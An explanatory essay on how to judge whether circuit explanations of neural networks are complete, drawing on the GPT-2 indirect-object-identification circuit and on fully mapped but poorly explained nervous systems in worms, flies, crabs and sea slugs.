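# How to tell whether a circuit explanation of a neural network is complete

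## What a circuit explanation is and what it can leave out

A circuit explanation describes how particular parts inside an artificial neural network produce one of its behaviours. Nobody designs those parts by hand. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough, so engineers can read every weight and still not know how the network reaches an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out the network's method from its weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's interest in circuits to a research programme that Chris Olah and colleagues set out in 2020, which treated a network as a set of understandable features joined by understandable algorithms. Work on language models followed soon after.

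A circuit explanation can be right in everything it mentions and still omit something the network uses. The field has no agreed way to detect such omissions. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the lack of accepted measures of faithfulness and completeness among the field's main problems.

### Parts that share a stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to that token coming next.

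Between input and output, each position in the text has its own running list of numbers, its residual stream. In GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, the list has 768 entries. It starts as a code for the token and its position, and each of the model's 12 layers then adds to it. Leaving out some technical details, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, give the update for one layer as a plain sum:

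new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

Because the parts add to the stream rather than overwrite it, a part in layer 9 can use what a part in layer 3 added. Each layer's attention output comes from several attention heads running in parallel. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer and 144 in all. A head computes how much weight to give each position up to the current one (how much it "attends" to each), then copies information from those positions into the stream at the current position. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, transforms the information at each position separately, so only heads can move information between positions.

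We can therefore draw a model as a graph, with attention heads and MLPs as the nodes and the paths between them through the residual stream as the edges. A circuit is a subset of those nodes and edges that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour.

To check such a claim, researchers need a way to switch off parts of the model. Later parts need an input from every head, so researchers replace a head's output with an uninformative value. This is called ablation. Zero is the simplest value but not a very good one, since later parts may depend on the head's usual output as a constant. Researchers commonly use the head's average output over many similar sentences instead. This keeps what the sentences share, such as their grammar, and averages out what differs between them, such as the names. To run a circuit alone, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the model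 still shows the behaviour.

### Mary and John

The founding circuit explanation for language models is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examined how GPT-2 small continues sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They measured performance by the logit difference, which in this example is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

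A short procedure is enough to solve the task, and Wang and colleagues claim that the model implements it:

1. Find the names that have occurred so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

They found the responsible heads by working backwards from the output. They first ran the model on a matching sentence with three unrelated names and saved each head's output. Then, in the run on the original sentence, they substituted these saved outputs one head at a time, along selected routes only, and measured how much the logit difference changed. This identified the heads that act directly on the answer. They repeated the procedure to find the heads those depend on, and so on towards the input. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. If each head is counted only at the word positions where it matters, the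 circuit covers 1.1% of the model's head-and-position pairs.

| Class | Heads | Role in the Mary and John sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and record that the name has come up before, and where |
| Induction heads | 4 | Produce a similar record by another route, using what the previous-token heads copied |
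| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final word, use that record to turn the name movers away from "John" (S is for subject) |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are ablated |

Researchers now use other methods, such as following a computation through a replacement model, a more readable network trained to stand in for parts of the original. *Circuit Tracing*, part of a line of work that dates from 2025, takes this approach. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have replicated and extended it. But the IOI circuit remains a reference point. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit, calls IOI the most-replicated task in circuit discovery and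 uses the known heads to check whether its algorithms find the right components. Because so many people have re-examined this circuit, its gaps are unusually well documented.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three standards for judging a circuit, and later work has mostly kept the names. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. Their circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the behaviour, and minimal if every component in it is needed. Minimality is necessary because the entire model would otherwise qualify as a perfectly faithful and complete circuit without explaining anything about the behaviour.

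Wang and colleagues use an example to show why completeness is separate from faithfulness. If a model contains two identical circuits side by side, and either one is enough to give the right answer, an explanation that lists only one is fully faithful but omits half the mechanism. They test for completeness by removing the same subset of parts from the circuit and from the full model, then checking that both change alike. In the example, removing the listed circuit leaves nothing in the explanation, while the model still answers correctly.

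Other papers use "completeness" for something simpler. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) defines it as the share of the behaviour that remains after ablating the whole circuit, so zero is ideal. An 11-neuron circuit in that paper scored 0.2. This removal test is roughly the subset test with the entire circuit as the removed subset. A reader who sees a circuit called "complete" has to check which test the claim is based on.

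### Four ways to be incomplete

Both tests concern the list of parts. An explanation also includes what the parts do and the range of inputs over which they do it, and any of these can be incomplete. The IOI circuit has had four kinds of gaps.

The most obvious thing a circuit explanation can leave out is a component. All 26 parts in the table are attention heads, because Wang and colleagues chose to study heads and left the MLPs running in their main experiments. In a side experiment, ablating any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but ablating all of them after the first layer took the logit difference from about 3.5 to −1.1, so the model now gave "John" the higher logit. The MLPs evidently do something the task requires, and the circuit explanation leaves it out. The test that produced the 87% figure could not have revealed this omission, because the MLPs were running during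 that test too.

A part can also be on the list, with a correct description, and still do things the description does not predict, which is called unexplained activity. Wang and colleagues guessed that one of the negative name movers, head 7 in layer 10, helps the model hedge its predictions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied the same head on ordinary web text and found that it has a more general role. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, it lowers the logit of a second "love". They then deleted everything the head does except this mechanism, and 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. The other 23% or so has no description, even though they present the head as having one main role. Most heads seem harder to describe fully.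 Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and estimated that about 90% perform at least two different tasks, so an account of what a head does for Mary and John may cover a small part of what it does.

An explanation may also fail to cover some inputs. In the original sentences, one name always occurs twice and the other once. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, inserted the words "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. Both names then occur twice, so the algorithm's second step discards both. GPT-2 small still favours the right name about 89% of the time, so it must be doing something beyond the three steps. The circuit alone also outperformed the full model on these sentences, with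 a logit difference of 2.72 against 2.12. Nainani and colleagues attribute this to the ablation, which had cut the routes through which the second "Mary" would have caused confusion.

Some cases that a circuit explanation leaves out have the same sentence structure as the cases it covers. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 300 ordinary IOI prompts in which the object handed over was one of eight things. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about "the keys" and on only 19 of the other 255, although no step of the algorithm involves the object. The study is small, and it counts any first word other than the right name as a failure, so the model did not necessarily choose the wrong person when it failed. But that scoring reveals a limit of the logit difference, which compares only the two names. In the IOI data from *Towards Principled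 Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024), the right name outscored the wrong one in about 99% of sentences but was the model's actual prediction in only about 91%, so in about 8% of sentences a third word outscored both names. The circuit explains how the model chooses between the two names, but not whether it predicts a name at all.

The last kind of gap is a wrong account of what the parts compute. According to Wang and colleagues, the S-inhibition heads pass on a signal about the position of the first "John". They expected it to encode mainly the distance between the two Johns, but said they had no complete answer. Kissane and colleagues found that it instead encodes whether the repeated name first appeared before or after the word "and". To test this, they replaced the output of the two attention layers involved with the output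 from a heavily altered sentence, which had new names, filler at the start and more filler between the two uses of the repeated name. As long as the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and", 93% of the logit difference survived, measured against zeroing that output. Only 43% survived when the only change to the sentence was replacing "and" with "alongside".

None of the scores above measures what I find telling about this correction, because the same heads stay on the list and the circuit performs exactly as before when run alone.

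The description of what the heads pass to one another was wrong, and tests that switch parts on and off barely check such descriptions. This kind of gap may well become more common, because software has made good progress at locating circuits, while explaining what the located parts do is still slow (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*).

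### Showing that nothing else is at work

A few good interventions can be enough to show that a mechanism exists. When Wang and colleagues disrupted the signal from the S-inhibition heads, the name movers' attention shifted towards "John", which is solid evidence that the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers. The claim that no other mechanism contributes is stronger, because it covers every remaining part of the model and every input in scope. Even the subset test, which covers only one of the four gaps, is impractical to run in full. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, and Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Researchers disagree about how much completeness is worth the effort. Someone who wants to adjust a known mechanism may need little of it, but someone who wants to rule out a second, unwanted mechanism in a model that behaves well under testing needs the stronger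 claim. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees may fail unexpectedly if they rest on incomplete understanding.

Neuroscientists have for decades faced the question of whether a circuit explanation is complete, and later work has had time to confirm or overturn many of their explanations. Circuit research on language models is only a few years old. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) argues that both fields have tended to mistake finding the parts that matter for explaining what they do. In the paper's example, speech researchers knew where the relevant brain circuits were long before they had a good account of what each one contributes. That account came only after theorists had proposed specific computational steps to look for.

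Ablation can also mislead people in ways that interventions on brains have. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing one brain region disrupted the bird's song at once, while permanently destroying the region caused only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream, so its effect was larger than the region's own contribution to singing.

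The comparison is weak in one respect, because most neuroscientists can record only a fraction of the cells they study, whereas an interpretability researcher can read every weight and activation. The researcher might hope that full access would have prevented the mistakes. We can test that hope against a few small nervous systems, because anatomists have mapped their individual connections.

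## Nervous systems that were fully mapped but not explained

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses where they pass signals to one another. It resembles the graph of heads and MLPs that interpretability researchers start from, but it contains less information. Every weight in a language model has a known size and sign, whereas an image of a synapse does not show how strongly one neuron drives the next, and often does not show whether it excites or inhibits it. This missing information accounts for some, but not all, of the trouble biologists have had in getting from wiring to function.

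### One wiring diagram, several circuits

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of about 27 neurons that drives stomach movements in the crab *Cancer borealis*. Physiologists mapped its connections decades ago by recording from neurons they could recognise from one animal to the next, so they had data on the neurons' activity as well as their anatomy. The ganglion produces two rhythms. The pyloric rhythm runs continuously in three phases and depends on a group of electrically coupled pacemaker neurons. The gastric mill rhythm is intermittent and needs input from outside the ganglion to start.

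The neurons of one rhythm have many connections with those of the other, and several switch from firing in time with one to firing in time with the other. The set of neurons that produces the pyloric rhythm can therefore change while the wiring stays the same. Researchers usually draw the two rhythms as separate circuits, which is convenient but not quite accurate.

Much of the reconfiguring comes from neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin, dopamine and the neuropeptides (short protein-like chains) that change how neurons behave over seconds, minutes or hours. They can affect every neuron and synapse in the ganglion. A synapse visible under the microscope may do nothing under one chemical condition and become strong under another, and a neuron that had been firing steadily may start firing in bursts. These changes can start or stop a whole rhythm, alter its speed or shift the order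 in which neurons fire. The wiring diagram limits which circuits are possible, but which one is active depends on the neuromodulators present. Because neuromodulators can diffuse some distance or arrive through the circulation, an electron microscope cannot show which neurons they will reach.

Even without neuromodulators, the wiring diagram would not be enough to predict the rhythm. In one experiment, physiologists took two neurons from the ganglion that do not normally connect and used a computer to simulate inhibitory synapses between them, so that each silenced the other in turn. They could greatly change the period of this alternation by adjusting either the strength of the artificial synapses or one of the electrical currents inside a neuron. The wiring diagram, two neurons and two arrows, was the same at every period.

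Something like the crab's switching can happen in a language model. The weights stay fixed, but the prompt changes which positions the attention heads attend to, and so which routes through the network carry information. A circuit found on one kind of prompt may be one of several that the same weights support.

### The worm's map and the worm's signals

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and in 1986 biologists published a map of their connections, assembled from electron micrographs. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, many people hailed the map as a blueprint for how signals flow in the brain. The map was not quite complete. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) points to a major gap among the neurons of the ventral cord. Earlier attempts at a whole diagram had filled that gap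 by assuming that some neurons were typical of others.

Biologists immediately used the map to choose which cells to kill with a laser, and so found the neurons a worm needs to move away from a light touch. But the map was a poor guide to which connections mattered, and researchers who had guessed the flow of information from the number of synapses were mostly wrong. The touch-sensing neurons in the tail form 31 synapses with 11 classes of neurons, and only one of those classes is essential for the response. Two chemical synapses and two gap junctions (direct electrical connections) link that class to the sensors. For touch to the head, the essential link is two synapses out of 58.

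Some of the wiring is ambiguous in principle. The sensory neuron ADL detects a pheromone, and its chemical synapses make the worm avoid it, while its gap junctions promote gathering with other worms. The map includes both sets of connections but doesn't show which behaviour the worm will show. Nearly four decades after the map, Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, wrote that the circuits underlying the worm's behaviour were still incompletely described and the functions of many neurons were unknown.

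A more direct approach is to stimulate each neuron and see which others respond. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, did this for most of the worm's head. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light and glow according to their calcium level, a sign of activity. Every 30 seconds they aimed a light pulse of half a second or less at a single neuron and recorded the rest. Across 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of the possible pairs in the head.

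The statistical test counted a pair as functionally connected only if stimulating the first neuron reliably produced a response in the second. About 6% of pairs passed. Neurons with a direct connection on the map were more likely to pass than neurons without one, so the map was informative. But many directly wired pairs counted as functionally non-connected, which required evidence that the second neuron did not respond, not just a failure to detect a response.

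Such results are hard to compare with a wiring diagram because a signal can reach a neuron by many indirect routes. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network, using synapse counts for connection strengths and gene expression to estimate their signs, and compared the simulated responses with the real ones. The simulation's R² was below zero, on a scale where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

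Wrong connection strengths and signs were an obvious possible cause of the poor match. For example, the sensory neuron AFD has the chemical machinery to inhibit its partner AIY but excites it through a neuropeptide. The team therefore fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, without allowing any connection that was not on the map. The match improved but remained poor.

They then looked for signals that do not travel through synapses. Neurons can also release neuropeptides and other transmitters into the surrounding fluid, where they diffuse to other cells. Worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31* have trouble releasing them this way. In 18 such worms, a smaller share of neuron pairs were functionally connected than in normal worms, and the responses agreed somewhat better with the wiring. The clearest case is a neuron called RID, which has few and weak outgoing connections. Stimulating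 it in normal worms produced strong responses in three types of neuron, though the simulation had predicted none. In the mutants, those responses shrank or vanished. A wider search found 53 pairs that seem to communicate only outside synapses, many of them about as fast as other pairs.

However, Randi and colleagues immobilised their worms during recording, and genetic changes had made the strain sluggish. When free to move, it crawled at 0.02 mm per second under the drug used in the experiment, compared with 0.15 mm per second for normal worms. Responses to the same stimulation also varied between trials and between worms, sometimes even in sign.

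Separate work also suggests that the anatomical map omits a whole channel of communication between neurons. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) combined data on which neurons make each neuropeptide and which have the matching receptors to draft a second, "wireless" connectome. On average, neurons have more connections in this network than in the synaptic one, although a matching neuropeptide and receptor show only that two neurons could communicate.

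The two maps also differ in their larger organisation. In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) grouped the same 188 head neurons once by wiring and once by measured responses. The wiring gave 20 groups and the responses gave six. The similarity between the two groupings was 0.105, where 1 means identical and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Only the neurons of the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, formed a distinct group both times, possibly because the pharynx has just two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system. Only one pair of neurons, AVEL and AVER, was among the best connected in both maps. Anyone who had used the connectome to identify the important neurons or the functional modules would have got most of them wrong.

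In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* (2024), Matthew Creamer and colleagues from the same Princeton laboratory recovered much of the missing agreement between the map and recorded activity. They fitted a model to the stimulation recordings, allowing one neuron to influence another directly only where the connectome has a synapse. They then stimulated neurons in the model and compared the results with recordings from worms they had not used for fitting. The model predicted responses 92% as well as repeated measurements of those responses matched each other. It could also account for responses between neurons with no direct connection, as signals that passed through several other neurons. Performance fell sharply when the team shuffled the wiring but kept the same number of connections, and adding connections that are not on the map did not improve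 it.

The shuffled comparison makes this persuasive, since a flexible model might otherwise have fitted the data with almost any wiring. The 92% is harder to interpret because it is measured against how well responses repeat between animals. They repeat imperfectly, so the model could miss a signal that varies from worm to worm without its score dropping much. Creamer told The Transmitter that this variability could hide some signalling outside synapses, and that such signalling may matter a great deal for an individual pair even if it is a small part of the total.

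I think the two results are mostly compatible. Randi and colleagues showed that some signals bypass the wiring, and the mutant worms are good evidence for that. The poor overall match was weaker evidence, because it also depended on the model they used to turn wiring into predictions. A prediction can fail because the explanation is missing parts, or because someone derived the wrong consequences from the right parts.

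Creamer and colleagues still needed recordings from living worms to fit the connection strengths, and the fitted strengths predict responses but don't explain what the neurons compute. An interpretability researcher starts with a network's weights, so in a sense starts where Creamer and colleagues finished. Even so, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) describes the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

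### The fly's brain and nerve cord

A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons in its brain and another 20,000 in its ventral nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord. Earlier connectomes covered the two separately, and researchers had matched only a minority of the neurons that run between them through the neck. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) maps both in a single female fly. Software traced the neurons, and 155 proofreaders spent about three and a half years correcting its errors.

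The joint map bears on an old argument about what controls movement. In the classical view, the senses send information to a central executive in the brain, which selects an action and sends commands down to the motor circuits. Bates and colleagues call this the "classical sandwich", with cognition as the filling between sensing and action. Some researchers have assigned the executive role in insects to the central complex, a region for navigation, or to the mushroom body, a region for learning associations. In the rival view, control is spread over many loops between sensing and action, and the higher regions intervene in only some of them.

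No laboratory can stimulate every neuron in a fly and record all the others, so Bates and colleagues estimated influence from the wiring. They injected a steady simulated signal into a chosen neuron and let it spread. Each connection was weighted by its share of the receiving neuron's input synapses, and the influence score came from the level at which each target neuron settled. They computed about 24 billion of these scores.

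The strongest influence on most groups of output neurons, which control muscles, glands and internal organs, came from sensory neurons in the same part of the body. For instance, the muscles of the pharynx are influenced most strongly by sensors in the pharynx, and they stimulate those sensors when they move. Longer connections link these local loops. The map also has 1,316 neurons descending from the brain to the cord, more than the 1,031 output neurons they help to control. This is surprising if the descending neurons carry a small set of commands. The central complex and the network containing most of the mushroom body had little influence on the output neurons. Bates and colleagues propose that these regions supervise certain behaviours rather than selecting every behaviour.

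This is a serious challenge to the classical view, but it rests mainly on anatomy, which can mislead. The influence scores do not distinguish excitation from inhibition. Bates and colleagues write that the scores do not demonstrate functional connections and are "no substitute for experiments". They grouped the neurons running through the neck by their connections and assigned each group a tentative role, such as walking or feeding, although researchers already knew the function of only 9.3% of these neurons. In the worm, groups based on wiring mostly did not match groups based on signalling. Nobody has yet made the same comparison across the whole fly.

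The map is also less complete than the word "connectome" suggests. Only 18% of the synapses the software detected have an identified neuron on both sides, though the pattern of connections between cell types agrees closely with earlier maps. The best evidence against a central executive, apart from the wiring, is that disrupting the central complex or the mushroom body has limited and specific effects on behaviour, whereas disrupting a true central executive should impair behaviour more.

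### A worm's brain in a fly's body

If a connectome is hard to interpret, researchers can also run it in a simulated body and see whether the animal behaves normally. In early 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, published a video of a virtual fly that, by the company's account, moved under the control of an "uploaded" brain. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how the company had joined a published fly connectome to a published model of the fly's body using deep reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error training method. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the result was not a full copy of a fly.

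In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington responded by putting a worm's connectome into a fly's body to show what such a video can fail to prove.

The fly's body moves in a physics simulator and sends sensory signals to a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons, whose connection strengths stay fixed. One reviewer of the paper noted that Brunton and colleagues deliberately connected these signals in a way that makes no sense. Activity then spreads through the worm's neurons, and a decoder, which is an ordinary artificial network, turns the activity of the motor neurons into commands for the fly's leg muscles. Training rewards the system for imitating the walk of real flies and changes only the decoder.

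The sphinx walks realistically even though its simulated nervous system is a worm's, which did not evolve to control legs. Its walking cannot show that the simulated neurons do what a fly's neurons do, because the trained decoder learned to turn whatever activity it received into a walk. Matching an animal's behaviour therefore does not validate the parts of a model, at least when another part was free to learn to compensate for them.

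That condition matters for language models. Wang and colleagues ran the IOI circuit alone without retraining anything, so no decoder could make up for a wrong component. But researchers train a replacement model to reproduce the original's activity, and it could learn to do so through a different computation.

Three reviewers for the journal eLife broadly welcomed the warning but wanted more evidence. The most important omission was a null control, a run of the same method on a system with nothing to find. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network could have worked as well as the worm's, but they did not test one. A reviewer asked them to substitute a random network, shuffle the worm's wiring or use a simpler system that changes over time. Without those runs, we know that a wrong connectome can be good enough, but not whether the worm's wiring contributed anything.

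Two reviewers suggested that the decoder may have been using real rhythm-producing circuits in the worm, since worms crawl by rhythmic bending and walking is rhythmic too. One of them also doubted that the method would work as well for behaviours such as visual navigation. These objections weaken the claim that the model is scientifically meaningless, but a worm's rhythm adapted to a fly's legs would still be a wrong explanation of how flies walk.

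Comparing a connectome with other wiring can provide some evidence that its structure is useful. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu et al., 2026) trained a controller built on the wiring of an adult fly's brain to move a simulated fly. The controller learned from less experience than the other networks tested. This suggests that the fly's wiring is a helpful starting point for learning to move a fly's body, but it isn't evidence that the trained controller uses each neuron as a fly does.

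Brunton and colleagues knew that their model was wrong because they had built it that way. But if they had used a fly's connectome and connected the senses properly, one reviewer asked, could anything in the trained model have revealed whether it was meaningful? Creamer and colleagues' work on the worm offers a partial answer, because it included two checks that a walking fly doesn't provide. Their model had to predict how individual neurons would respond to stimulation in worms it had not seen, and it did much worse when the wiring was shuffled.

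## Textbook neural circuits that were later revised

Biologists mapped the wiring of the worm and fly nervous systems before they could explain how those systems worked. For some smaller circuits, physiologists first had a simple explanation supported by good experiments, and it entered the textbooks before anyone had measured how much it left out.

### The sea slug's gill

The sea slug *Aplysia californica* pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout nearby. The withdrawal shrinks if a weak touch is repeated, which is called habituation and is one of the simplest forms of learning. The slug's neurons are large and easy to record from, so Eric Kandel and colleagues hoped to trace both the behaviour and the learning to individual cells.

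*Parallel processing in an identified neural circuit* (Leonard and Edstrom, 2004) describes what it calls the Kupfermann–Kandel model of the gill reflex in *Aplysia*. According to this model, a cluster of touch-sensitive cells, the LE neurons, connects directly to six motor neurons that move the gill, and these one-synapse connections, working in parallel, adequately explain the reflex. Kupfermann, Pinsker and colleagues, in *Central and peripheral control of gill movements in aplysia*, also concluded that pathways through the abdominal ganglion, which contains these cells, were both necessary and sufficient for the reflex.

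*Habituation in Aplysia* (Glanzman, 2009) describes two 1970 papers that provided the evidence on learning. The researchers repeatedly touched the skin while recording from a gill motor neuron called L7, and L7's response shrank along with the gill's movement. They then took out the ganglion, leaving it attached by a nerve to a small piece of siphon skin. Stimulating the skin still changed L7's voltage, and the change still shrank with repetition. Finally, they made a single sensory neuron fire repeatedly by injecting current into it, and the voltage change it caused in L7 shrank in the same way. A weakening synapse between the sensory neuron and L7 was therefore a plausible mechanism for habituation.

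None of these experiments measured what share of L7's input passes through that synapse. Physiologists needed to record from many cells at once to find out what else was active. Zecevic, Wu and colleagues stained the ganglion with a voltage-sensitive dye, recorded from it with an array of light detectors, and reported the result in *Hundreds of neurons in the Aplysia abdominal ganglion are active during the gill-withdrawal reflex* (1989). The review *Complexities of a simple system* (2003) points out that a neuron can be active without contributing to the withdrawal, but it also reports that hundreds of neurons outside the central ganglia are known to take part.

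Hickie, Cohen and Balaban (1997), in *The synapse between LE sensory neurons and gill motoneurons*, estimated how much this synapse contributes to a gill motor neuron's response to touch. In five preparations, a light touch made a median of five LE neurons fire, with a median of 1.6 spikes each. The voltage change that LE spikes cause in the motor neuron was about 5% of the change that the touch caused. Recordings from the siphon nerve showed other neurons that respond quickly and to weaker touch, and these may supply much of the sensory input.

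Researchers found more of the missing input by studying the siphon, which withdraws along with the gill. According to Fischer, Jacobson and Demorest-Hayes (2014), in *Network processes involved in the mediation of short-term habituation in Aplysia*, up to 80% of the input that siphon motor neurons receive from a touch may arrive through interneurons, which sit between the sensory and motor cells. The motor neurons can also respond to touches too light to fire the LE neurons. When Fischer and colleagues wrote, the sensory neurons that detect these light touches were still unidentified because nobody had found their cell bodies.

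Researchers could therefore have exposed the gap much sooner with a simple test of whether the reflex still occurs when the siphon is touched too lightly to fire any LE neuron. Comparing the input from the known synapse with the total input, as Hickie and colleagues did, would also have exposed the gap and shown its size.

The 5% figure depends on how the siphon is touched, and the textbook circuit is more accurate for a firm tap than for a light one. Antonov, Antonova et al. (2003), in *Activity-Dependent Presynaptic Facilitation and Hebbian LTP Are Both Required and Interact*, attributed about a third of the siphon's response to the direct LE connections. They tapped a pinned siphon at about 20 grams per square millimetre. Fischer and colleagues tapped an unpinned siphon at about 4 grams per square millimetre, which is too weak to fire the LE neurons.

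The account of learning has held up better than the account of the reflex. Antonov and colleagues paired a tap on the siphon with a shock to the tail, after which the tap alone produced a larger withdrawal. Before training, they injected some preparations with a substance that blocks one process for strengthening the synapse, in three to six LE neurons. In others, they injected two or three motor neurons with a substance that blocks a different strengthening process. Either injection blocked the learning, so this form of learning depends on changes at a few synapses that carry only a minority of the signal.

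Leonard and Edstrom reject the whole model. They argue that the ganglion is not necessary, since the slug's peripheral nerve network can produce the gill movements without it, and that nobody had shown a causal link between the synaptic changes and the behaviour. The injection experiments are hard to reconcile with the second claim, at least for the siphon, though Leonard and Edstrom were writing about the gill.

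Later work has also narrowed the synaptic account of learning. In 1988 researchers grew sensory and motor neurons together in a dish and fired the sensory neuron in a pattern that imitated several sessions of habituation training. Glanzman reports that the synapse weakened but was back to normal a day later, whereas real training weakens it for longer. Repeated firing alone therefore did not explain lasting habituation.

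Fischer and colleagues also found a limit to the explanation of short-term habituation. When light taps came 30 seconds apart, a common interval in these experiments, the reflex habituated even though the LE neurons did not fire. Reduced activity in the unidentified sensory neurons was enough to account for the habituation.

Researchers also disagree about where the slug stores its memories. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2014), in *Reinstatement of long-term memory following erasure of its behavioral and synaptic expression*, studied sensitisation, in which the withdrawal grows stronger. They used treatments that reverse the growth of new synaptic contacts in a dish and seem to erase the memory in a live slug, but they could still bring the memory back. They suggest that the cell nucleus may hold the memory, while the synapses express it. *Transcriptional Changes Fade Prior to Long-Term Memory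 for Sensitization* complicates that idea, because most of the changes in gene activity caused by learning had faded before the slugs finished forgetting.

### Which way is it moving?

A single light detector can register that a spot has passed, but not which way it was moving. To recover the direction, a circuit has to compare signals from neighbouring detectors, for example by delaying one of the signals. Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt studied how beetles turn in response to moving patterns, and in 1956 they proposed that the delayed signal is multiplied by its neighbour's. In 1965 Horace Barlow and William Levick proposed that in the rabbit's retina the delayed signal instead cancels its neighbour's.

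Suppose a spot takes 50 milliseconds to travel between a left and a right detector, and both circuits use a delay of 50 milliseconds and prefer rightward motion:

| Spot moves | Hassenstein–Reichardt: delay the left signal, then multiply | Barlow–Levick: delay the right signal, then cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Left arrives at 50 ms and right at 50 ms, so the circuit responds | Left arrives at 0 ms and right at 100 ms, too late to cancel it, so the circuit responds |
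| Left | Right arrives at 0 ms and left at 100 ms, so there is no response | Right arrives at 50 ms and left at 50 ms, so they cancel and there is no response |

Both circuits respond to rightward motion but not to leftward motion, so an observer cannot tell them apart from their responses alone. For decades, researchers could measure only such responses in flies. Theorists fitted their models to the flies' behaviour and to downstream neurons, which left the models under-constrained, according to *The computation of directional selectivity in the Drosophila OFF motion pathway*.

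In the fruit fly's visual system, two types of neuron are the first to respond selectively to the direction of motion. T4 cells respond to moving edges that brighten the scene, and T5 cells to edges that darken it. In *Complementary mechanisms create direction selectivity in the fly*, Haag, Arenz and colleagues (2016) recorded calcium signals from T4 cells that prefer upward motion. They used a telescope to aim light at single columns of the visual system, each of which corresponds to one point in the fly's view. They flashed each column alone, then flashed neighbouring columns in sequence and compared the response with the sum of the individual responses.

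Multiplication should make the response to the preferred sequence larger than the sum and leave the response to the opposite sequence equal to it. Cancellation should leave the response to the preferred sequence equal to the sum and make the response to the opposite sequence smaller. The T4 cells showed both effects, with enhancement on the side of the cell's field of view that an upward-moving object reaches first and suppression on the other side.

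Haag and colleagues combined the two in a simple model with inputs from three adjacent columns:

response = (1 + 5E)(1 + 5D) / (1 + 10S)

D is the direct signal from the middle column, E is the delayed enhancing signal from one side, and S is the delayed suppressing signal from the other. If we treat each signal as either 0 or 1, a flash in the middle alone gives a response of 6. With a well-timed flash on the enhancing side beforehand, the response is 6 × 6 = 36. With one on the suppressing side instead, it is 6/11, or about 0.5. (In the actual model the signals rise and fade gradually, so the contrast is less extreme.)

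With both mechanisms, the model responded much more strongly to motion in one direction than in the opposite direction, over a wide range of speeds. With only one of them, it responded almost as strongly to both directions. But all three versions behaved much alike in a simulation of the cells downstream, which subtract the signals for opposite directions from each other. Recordings from those cells therefore could not have shown that each classical model was only half of the mechanism.

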